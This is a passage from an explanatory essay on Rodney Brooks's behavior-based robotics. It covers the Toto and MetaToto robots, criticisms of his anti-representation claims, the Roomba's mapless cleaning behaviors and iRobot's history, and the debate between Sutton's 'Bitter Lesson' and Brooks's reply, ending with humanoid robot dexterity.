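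Suppose, with invented numbers, that Toto is at landmark A and the goal is D. One route runs through B, with legs of 3 m and 6 m, and the other through C, with legs of 5 m and 2 m. The signal from D reaches A with a total of 9 m by way of B and 7 m by way of C, so Toto heads for C, although B is closer. At C, the behavior for that place gives the next direction, so no part of the robot holds the whole route.

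Toto could also detect that a route had failed, update its map and find another, which Herbert could not do. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, where a marker on the robot's base drew its path on the floor.

Readers have taken Brooks to reject three different things, and Toto helps to separate them.

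| Claim | What it rules out | Does it hold for Toto? |
|---|---|---|
| No central representation | One store of knowledge that the whole system consults | Yes, the map is spread over many behaviors |
| No explicit representation | Symbols or data structures that a program can read, copy and recombine | Yes in this strict sense, although each landmark has its own behavior |
| No representation at all | Anything inside the robot that stands for something outside it | No |

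By 1991 Brooks defended only the first two. He called it "invalid" to criticize him for allowing no representation, and said he had always accepted partial models. Jordanous writes that Brooks denied that the robot Toto's map was a representation, but *Intelligence Without Reason* calls it one. The map was a world model in the ordinary sense, and the remaining dispute was about its form.

Other critics went further and questioned whether Brooks's robots lacked representations at all. Kirsh noted that the robots' wires carry messages that vary with features of the surroundings. If that is enough for representation, even the simplest of these robots had it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concluded that Brooks's systems have "as much or as little representation as traditional AI", and that Brooks had rejected central control rather than representation.

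Brooks cited some evidence for that narrower claim from a patient known as TOB, who could talk about a dolphin's habitat and training when shown a picture of one. When asked in words what a dolphin was, TOB thought it was either a fish or a bird. Access to knowledge in a single central store should not depend so much on how someone asks for it. But TOB clearly had stored knowledge about dolphins, so the case supports distributed representation rather than the absence of representation.

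Lynn Andrea Stein, also at the MIT laboratory, then brought Toto a step closer to the older design with an extension called MetaToto, described in *Imagination and Situated Cognition* (Stein 1991). Toto could not accept a command to visit a place it had never been, because no behavior stood for that place. MetaToto photographed a floor plan and calculated roughly what the sonars and compass would read at each point in it. The existing behaviors processed these readings and built the map as if the robot had driven the route. MetaToto could then drive to places it had only "imagined".

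Stein acknowledged that this was a step toward traditional world models, but argued that the imagined readings were different because the robot recalculated them at each moment and kept none of them. However, the robot did keep the map it built from them, and that map guided it afterward.

### What an insect can't do

Audiences often told Brooks that his method could never do some particular task. He replied that nobody dismisses a medical expert system because it can't climb mountains. He wrote that it is equally unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess.

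That is a good defense of a young research program, but it doesn't show that the program will extend to chess. Brooks saw this difficulty, since he claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence. He asked for the same patience that symbolic AI had received, and he got it, but nearly thirty years later Jordanous saw no sign of behavior-based AI becoming the dominant approach.

Kirsh had a more precise version of the complaint. He accepted that a creature can do a great deal without concepts if its surroundings provide enough cues. A jigsaw puzzle is like this. The gap and the piece together settle whether the piece fits, and a correct move never spoils a later one. He then listed five kinds of activity where cues run out:

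- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict
- preparing for things that are out of sensor range or in the future
- using advice or a recipe, which someone else has written from another point of view
- solving problems, such as how much paper a package needs
- creative activity, including much of language and music

Simple behaviors might be enough to pour and stir tea, but someone first has to count the guests, set out enough cups, and load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlor. Kirsh thought these tasks required concepts. Having the concept "red", for instance, means knowing that apples and paint can both be red and that other things might be too.

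Learning raises the same issue. If a robot recognizes soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle, that skill won't help it recognize a coffee cup. A person or a program has to find what the two objects have in common.

Kirsh submitted this reply in November 1987, before Toto existed. Toto addresses a small part of it. The robot could head for a landmark far outside its sensor range, and Brooks used it to show that such systems can have goals, plans and expectations. But Toto could use its map only to get to places, and Brooks reported no robot that handled the rest of the list.

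Parts of Kirsh's case also rest on his not seeing how a machine could manage without concepts, which is a weak argument. Neural networks now recognize objects and follow written advice without hand-coded concepts. This is less of a problem for Kirsh than it might appear, because he defined concepts by what a creature can do with them and allowed that a machine might have them without containing anything that looks like a symbol.

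### Intelligence without a body

Etzioni argued that even researchers who want to build complete agents in real environments don't need robots, because an operating system or a database can serve as the environment. Software is cheaper to experiment with and avoids problems of perception and movement that he considered peripheral. He and Daniel Weld built a working example, the Internet Softbot. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how it acted through file commands, mail and file transfer, and sensed through the search services of the early internet.

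Brooks could fairly object to the word "peripheral", since the dispute was about whether perception is peripheral. A stronger reply would be that a softbot receives file names and addresses that human engineers have already defined, just as earlier AI programs were given symbols such as PERSON and CHAIR. His warning about simulations doesn't apply, however, because Etzioni's group did not create the internet to suit its program and did not control how it changed. In Brooks's terms, the softbot was situated, because it dealt with the here and now of a world, but not embodied.

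The stronger test came much later, from models trained mainly on text and images. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that solves the invariant subspace problem. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper gives a counterexample, and proof-checking software has verified a formal version. Anthropic did not first give the model a robot body. Such models don't vindicate hand-built symbol systems either, because they learn their internal representations from data.

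Defenders of the grounding hypothesis can answer that language models are grounded indirectly, because the physical experience of the people who wrote the text shaped it. Brooks cited the philosopher Mark Johnson's argument that much of language is metaphor drawn from physical experience, and a model trained on enough text might learn some of that structure.

This may well be true, but it gives up the practical part of the hypothesis. If a machine can get its grounding secondhand, its builders don't have to start with sensors and motors, and typed input is of great interest. A defender could say instead that a formal proof needs no grounding, since a checker can verify it without understanding it. In that case a machine can do first-rate intellectual work without the kind of meaning Brooks thought essential.

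Mathematics, however, is an easy subject for a mind without a body. Brooks recalled that Alan Turing had considered giving a thinking machine cameras, microphones and a way to move around. In 1948 Turing recommended starting with games and cryptanalysis instead, because "they require little contact with the outside world". Proving a theorem without a body shows that reasoning can come before a body, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine can learn to handle cups and chairs from descriptions alone.

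## The Roomba and Brooks's 2019 reply to Sutton

In 1990 Brooks and two MIT engineers founded the company that became iRobot. In 2002 it began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that used behavior-based control and reached millions of homes. The Roomba succeeded largely because it was cheap. Brooks also focused mainly on cost in 2019, when he disputed the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that growing computing power beats built-in human knowledge.

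### From the laboratory to the living room

In 1989, Brooks and Colin Angle, who had worked on Genghis's processors, helped start a project on small planetary rovers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. As Brooks recalled in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, they grew impatient to get robots into space and started their own company with Helen Greiner, a friend of Angle's whom Brooks had advised at MIT. They called it IS Robotics and had renamed it iRobot by 2001.

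Joe Jones, a researcher at MIT's AI laboratory, came up with the idea for the Roomba. In 1989 he built Rug Warrior, a small robot with bump sensors and a sweeper made from a bottle brush. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) wrote that it picked up simulated dirt at a demonstration but was not robust enough to clean his apartment. He joined iRobot in 1992. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the company then learned about cleaning from building large floor sweepers, about small mechanisms from making toys, and about spiral search paths from mine-hunting robots. In 1999 Jones and his colleague Paul Sandin proposed an inexpensive floor cleaner, and iRobot gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. The Roomba went on sale in September 2002 for about $200.

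### How the first Roomba cleaned without a map

A person vacuums in rows and remembers which parts are done. A robot can only do this if it can work out where it is, and Jones estimated that the necessary sensors would have added more than $1,000 to the Roomba's cost. Counting wheel turns was much cheaper, but wheels slip. The resulting errors build up until the robot misses whole areas of floor, as Jones and Mass (2004) explained in *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot*, a patent that iRobot applied for three months before the launch.

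The engineers therefore relied largely on random movement. Jones and Mass estimated that a randomly moving robot needs about five times as long as a perfectly systematic one to clean 98 percent of an empty room with high confidence. A simple model gives a similar figure. If a perfect sweeper needs time T, and the random robot's path falls evenly over the floor, the fraction still dirty after time t is about e^(−t/T). This fraction is about 37 percent after time T and falls to 2 percent after T ln 50, or about 3.9T.

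Furniture makes random cleaning slower because it divides a room into chambers, and the robot may take a long time to find the way out of one. Jones and Mass compared this to gas spreading slowly from one container into the next. Their remedy was to make the robot follow walls some of the time, which leads it through narrow gaps. The patent describes these main behaviors:

| Behavior | What the robot does | When |
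|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Drives forward at about 0.3 m per second | When no other behavior is active |
| Spiral | Circles outward in overlapping passes | At the start, until the first bump, and sometimes later in open areas |
| Wall following | Drives along a wall or a piece of furniture | After the spiral, then for a few meters at a time |
| Bounce | Turns to a random new heading away from an obstacle | After a bump, usually 6 to 13 times before it follows a wall again |
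| Escape | Turns sharply, or shuts off a jammed motor | When the sensors suggest that the robot is stuck |
| Cliff avoidance | Turns away from a drop, such as a stair | Immediately, ahead of everything else |

All of these could run on a processor with 256 bytes of working memory, about a quarter of what Genghis had. When two behaviors sent commands to the motors at once, a piece of code called an arbiter passed on the one with the higher priority. The robot was also round, with its wheels along its diameter, so it could always turn in place to get away from an object.

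The robot had no map, but it kept a few numbers about its recent past. One was the average distance between bumps, which it updated by adding three quarters of the old average to one quarter of the latest distance. If the average was 1 m and the robot then drove 3 m without a bump, the new average was 1.5 m. A high average indicated open floor, where a spiral works well, and a very low one indicated that the robot might be trapped among chair legs. If the robot registered 20 feet of travel without a bump, its wheels might be spinning in place, so it tried a spiral and then a sharp turn. Herbert could repeat the same failed action indefinitely, but the Roomba's counters and random turns made that much less likely. As a last resort, the Roomba stopped and signaled for help.

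Jones and Mass defined behaviors as layers of control that run in parallel, much as Brooks did. But in the 1986 design, a higher layer could replace or block particular messages inside a lower one. Each Roomba behavior instead sent a finished motor command to the arbiter. An engineer could therefore rewrite one behavior without rebuilding the others, which Hartley and Pipitone had found hard to do with subsumption. The Roomba also used counts of bumps and distances to switch between bouncing and wall following, much as the sequencer did in Gat's three-layer robots. The Roomba was behavior-based and drew heavily on subsumption, but it did not use subsumption in the strict sense.

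### Why later Roombas have maps

The first Roomba with a map appeared thirteen years after the original. iRobot (2015) announced the Roomba 980 at $899. It used a camera and a technique called visual simultaneous localization and mapping, which builds a map while working out the robot's position on it. The 980 cleaned open floor in parallel rows, returned to its charger when necessary, and then resumed until it had cleaned a whole level of the home.

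Researchers had studied this kind of mapping for decades, but it needed a lot of computing power. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) reported that getting it to run on a small embedded computer took considerable work. Angle compared the change to the Lewis and Clark expedition. According to Techlicious, he said the explorers took a year and a half to reach the Pacific without maps and only six months to return with them.

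The 980's map is evidence against Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model, because a bump sensor can't detect whether the robot has already cleaned the next room. The 980 still used the older reactive methods to steer around clutter, and it could keep navigating if a cat blocked its camera. In 1986 Brooks had put map making at level 3, above avoiding, wandering and exploring. The Roomba line developed in roughly that order, so its history fits his 1986 plan better than his later arguments against central models.

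The original Roomba had no map because a map was too expensive. Its success shows that simple behaviors can do a useful job cheaply, but not that robots are better off without maps. iRobot used maps elsewhere when they were worth the cost. Brooks wrote that the robots it sent to the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 could build maps, plan paths, and retrace their route if they lost contact with their operators.

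Alterio (2006), in *Robotics comes to home cleaning*, reported that iRobot had sold more than 1.5 million Roombas in a little over three years. By 2015 the company counted more than 14 million robots in homes. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gave a total of 55 million cleaning robots.

iRobot lost its independence despite these sales. Amazon agreed to buy the company but gave up after the European Union signaled its objection, and WBUR (2025) reported that Amazon had said it would pay a $94 million termination fee. In December 2025 iRobot entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy. iRobot (2026) announced on January 23 that it had emerged under the full ownership of Picea, a Shenzhen-based robot vacuum maker that had been its main contract manufacturer and a secured lender. iRobot kept its headquarters in Massachusetts and set up a separate American subsidiary to protect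 US customers' data.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", mainly because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps in the short term, but the gains level off. Search and learning keep improving with more computation and eventually overtake the hand-built program.

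Sutton's examples came from several fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

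Sutton conceded that using human knowledge need not conflict in principle with using computation. But he thought that in practice researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and that built-in knowledge tends to make a program harder to scale up. He wanted researchers to build in only general methods for discovering things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

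Six days later, Brooks replied with six objections in *A Better Lesson*. They concern the structure that people still build into learning systems, the human work those systems require, and their cost.

### How much structure people still build in

Brooks began with the convolutional neural network, then the standard design for labeling images. It applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so a network that learns to recognize a cat in one corner can recognize it in another. People designed this feature, and Brooks argued that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. For a color image 224 pixels on each side, for example, a unit connected to every pixel value has 150,528 weights to learn, while a filter covering a 3-by-3 patch has only 27, which the network reuses at every position.

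Sutton had mentioned convolution as one of the few things that modern vision systems build in. Later work showed that they need even less. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into square patches and let a general-purpose network called a transformer learn how the patches relate. After training on about 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them, and its largest versions took less computation to train than the best convolutional networks. This is the pattern Sutton described, and it contradicts Brooks's estimate of the computation required. Some human design still remained, since the network processes every patch with the same weights.

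Brooks also argued that image networks suffer because they lack color constancy, the human ability to see an object's color as stable when the lighting changes. He cited a network that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. This was weak evidence, because researchers had calculated where to put the tape to fool the network. Brooks gave up much of the point in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), where he listed color constancy among the ideas that image researchers had discarded and wrote that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical to their success.

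Brooks still maintained that people design the first stage of processing. Speech systems typically cut a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands before any learning begins. His third example, language models, is less convincing. They break text into tokens from a fixed set of about 50,000, but as Brooks described it, software chooses that set largely from statistics of the text. He also acknowledged that language models had succeeded without the experience of the real world that "everyone had expected" them to need, a notable concession from someone who had proposed the physical grounding hypothesis.

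### Where the human work goes

Brooks's most lasting objection was that machine learning moves human work instead of removing it. People have to collect and label the training images, and the labels contain what the system is supposed to learn. People also have to design the network and its training procedure. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work.

In 2025 Brooks added that thousands of people now prepare data sets. He also described the transformer network behind language models as a massive piece of human engineering.

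Sutton could accept some of this, because he wanted people to build general methods of learning. Once people have designed a good way to train networks, others can use it for speech, images and text, whereas Gat's robot Tooth needed a new control program for every new task. So the total hours people spend matter less than how many problems each hour helps to solve, and general methods have done very well on that measure.

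Brooks's robots were an awkward basis for criticizing Sutton. His group wrote the robots' behaviors by hand, and a programmer chose the order in which Genghis lifted its legs. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* had listed automatically building behaviors, and the connections between them, as unsolved problems, and learning is the obvious candidate for solving them. Brooks and Sutton had also started from a similar complaint. In 1987 Brooks objected that AI researchers did the hard work of dividing the world into objects before their programs began, and Sutton warned against building in simple ideas about space and objects. Brooks replaced those ideas with hand-built reflexes, whereas Sutton wanted a machine to discover what it needed.

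### Data, power and chips

Brooks pointed out that a person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions or billions. Language models have since narrowed this gap in one way, because they can often pick up a new task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than any person could read. Brooks also warned that training already cost more than individuals and even large university departments could afford, and that the electricity it used had a growing carbon footprint.

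Brooks doubted that computing power could keep up. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, was slowing, and faster machines now used more power. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain.

Language models still kept growing. Brooks noted in 2025 that as companies trained them more, the models represented each token with more and more numbers, with GPT-3 using 12,288. That growth fits Sutton's expectation that researchers would have much more computation to use. But Sutton's argument relied on computation getting cheaper, and companies can also build bigger models by spending more. Brooks cited the massive energy and server requirements as confirmation of his complaint about cost.

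Brooks's last objection was that engineers were turning to specialized chips to save power. He predicted that each new machine learning problem would need new hardware, and that people would have to work out which shortcuts a chip could take without changing the results. The second prediction has been more accurate. Engineers still put great effort into making networks run efficiently, but the same general types of AI chip now run networks for text, images and robots.

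Brooks concluded that "we have to take into account the total cost of any solution", including the human ingenuity it requires. This doesn't contradict Sutton's claim about which methods eventually perform best. A company choosing a controller for a $200 vacuum cleaner has to care about total cost, while a researcher who wants the most capable system in twenty years can reasonably follow Sutton.

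### Can robots learn to use their hands?

In his 2025 essay, Brooks applied this argument to humanoid robots. Figure and Tesla planned to train theirs largely on videos of people doing tasks. Brooks argued that video leaves out touch, the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He described two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She needs seven seconds normally and about four times as long when her fingertips are numbed.

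Engineers had good ways to record speech and images long before machines learned from them, but nothing comparable exists for touch. Brooks saw promise in a glove, built by a group at MIT, that carries a robot hand beside the wearer's own. The robot hand's touch sensors record what happens as the wearer controls it. When readers suggested that other sensors might make up for missing touch, Brooks replied that he was criticizing training from ordinary cameras alone.

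He also thought researchers were trying to make machines learn the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy, a rule that links the current sensor readings directly to the next action. Brooks suggested that people sometimes follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. In the 1980s he had built robots that linked sensing to action so they could avoid planning, but he now wanted machines to learn plans as well, perhaps as finite state machines.

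Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. According to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away. Both men had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that such robots need and Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots. Brooks wrote that investors had asked him why they should fund the company when humanoids would soon take over most jobs.

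Robots have already learned some useful skills by imitation. Brooks quoted his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method, in which a person guides a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and a neural network then learns to copy the recordings. Robots have learned to fold towels this way, although a towel can bunch up in a vast number of ways. That supports Sutton's preference for learning over hand-built rules, but folding a towel takes little precision or dexterity. Holson estimated from videos that the robots are accurate to about 1 to 3 cm, and they only have to open and close their hands to fold a towel.

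Brooks's prediction was about profitable use, which also requires reliability. A factory robot that handled 500 parts in a shift and succeeded 98 percent of the time would fail about 10 times, and someone would have to deal with those failures.

In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He dismissed much of what companies showed as "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Newman (2026) added in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Brooks also warned people to stay at least 3 meters from a full-size walking robot, because its powerful legs can injure someone if it falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions is about eight times as heavy, so a large humanoid may be dangerous even if a small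 one seems safe.
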